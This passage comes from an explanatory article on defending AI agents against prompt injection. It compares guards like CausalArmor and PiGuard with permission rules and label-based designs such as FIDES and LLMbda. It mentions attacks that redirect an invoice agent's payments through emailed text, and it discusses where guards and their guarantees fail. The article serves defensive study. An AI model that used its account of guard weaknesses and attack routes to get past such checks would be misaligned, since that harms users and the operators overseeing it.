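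|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the request | 65.0% | 72.7% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard | 55.1% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor was slower than PiGuard but caused far fewer ordinary tasks to fail. Kim and colleagues didn't include CaMeL or MELON in this comparison because they considered them unsuitable for tasks that require the agent to talk with the user. An operator may therefore have no ready-made alternative with a stronger guarantee. CausalArmor becomes less efficient under heavy attack, because it then cleans almost everything.

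Investigators can use influence scores without needing a guarantee. They can replay a run with a high-scoring piece of text removed, and if the score was misleading, they lose only some time. However, the guard CausalArmor replaces the agent's earlier reasoning with a placeholder, which Kim and colleagues note can make debugging harder. An operator should keep the original reasoning in a log that the agent can't read.

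Influence estimates might also improve designs that do give guarantees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists causal experiments on inputs as one way to make labels more precise, so that a model's output no longer has to carry the labels of all the model's inputs. But software would still have to regenerate the output from trusted sources to keep the guarantee.

Kim and colleagues say operators should not treat CausalArmor as a standalone solution. They suggest adding limited permissions, user confirmation, monitoring, limits on how often an agent can act, and regular checks that the scoring model still works. Adding layers helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose a guard misses 5% of attacks and a permission rule would allow 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both, but if the rule allows every attack the guard misses, 5% do. Attackers look for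 such overlaps, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites evidence that they can defeat a model and its guard together. A permission rule that doesn't use a language model therefore complements an influence-based guard better than a second model that reads the same text does.

### Designs that do give guarantees

A guarantee against all untrusted text requires a limit that holds whatever the text contains. Several designs described earlier have such limits, each with its own conditions.

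| Design | What holds for any untrusted text | What it depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules enforced outside the model | The agent can't take a forbidden action | Every action passing the check | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| FIDES with its integrity policy | A consequential call runs only if it is labelled trusted | Correct labels | Actions the policy permits in untrusted conversations |
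| LLMbda without endorsement | Untrusted text can't change results marked trusted | Correct labels | Effects on whether a run finishes |
| Regeneration from trusted sources | The new output comes only from trusted text | Correct labels | Effects on which trusted documents the system uses |
| Answers limited to true or false | Each answer passes on at most 1 bit | A limit on the number of answers | False answers |

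LLMbda's guarantee holds even if an attacker has fully compromised the model that writes the plan, as long as the plan doesn't endorse any untrusted data and the developer puts a check on every sensitive tool.

Guarantees also make some tasks impossible. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system that checks an agent's code before running it. It resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, but the number of tasks it completed fell from 15 of 21 to 8 when the developers turned its policies on. Many of the remaining problems are difficult for any design of this kind. The attack that replaced a payment file succeeded against CaMeL as well as LLMbda, and a label-based system could block it only by refusing the user's request.

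If an operator narrows the set of actions that explicit rules permit and enforces the rules the same way, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. A score threshold lacks this advantage. Raising CausalArmor's margin cleans more text, but Kim and colleagues warn that this may not lower attack success every time, because cleaning can also remove facts that help the agent choose correctly.

Someone still has to write the rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls translating a user's request into precise rules an open research problem. If a language model writes the rules, the guarantee is only that software will enforce them, even if they are mistaken. For the invoice agent, a person could write a simple rule that it may pay only the account the company directory lists for the payee the user named. If software enforces that rule on every payment, a stranger can't redirect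 Alice's money by email, however the email is worded. But if someone changes Alice's entry in the directory, her money will go to the new account.
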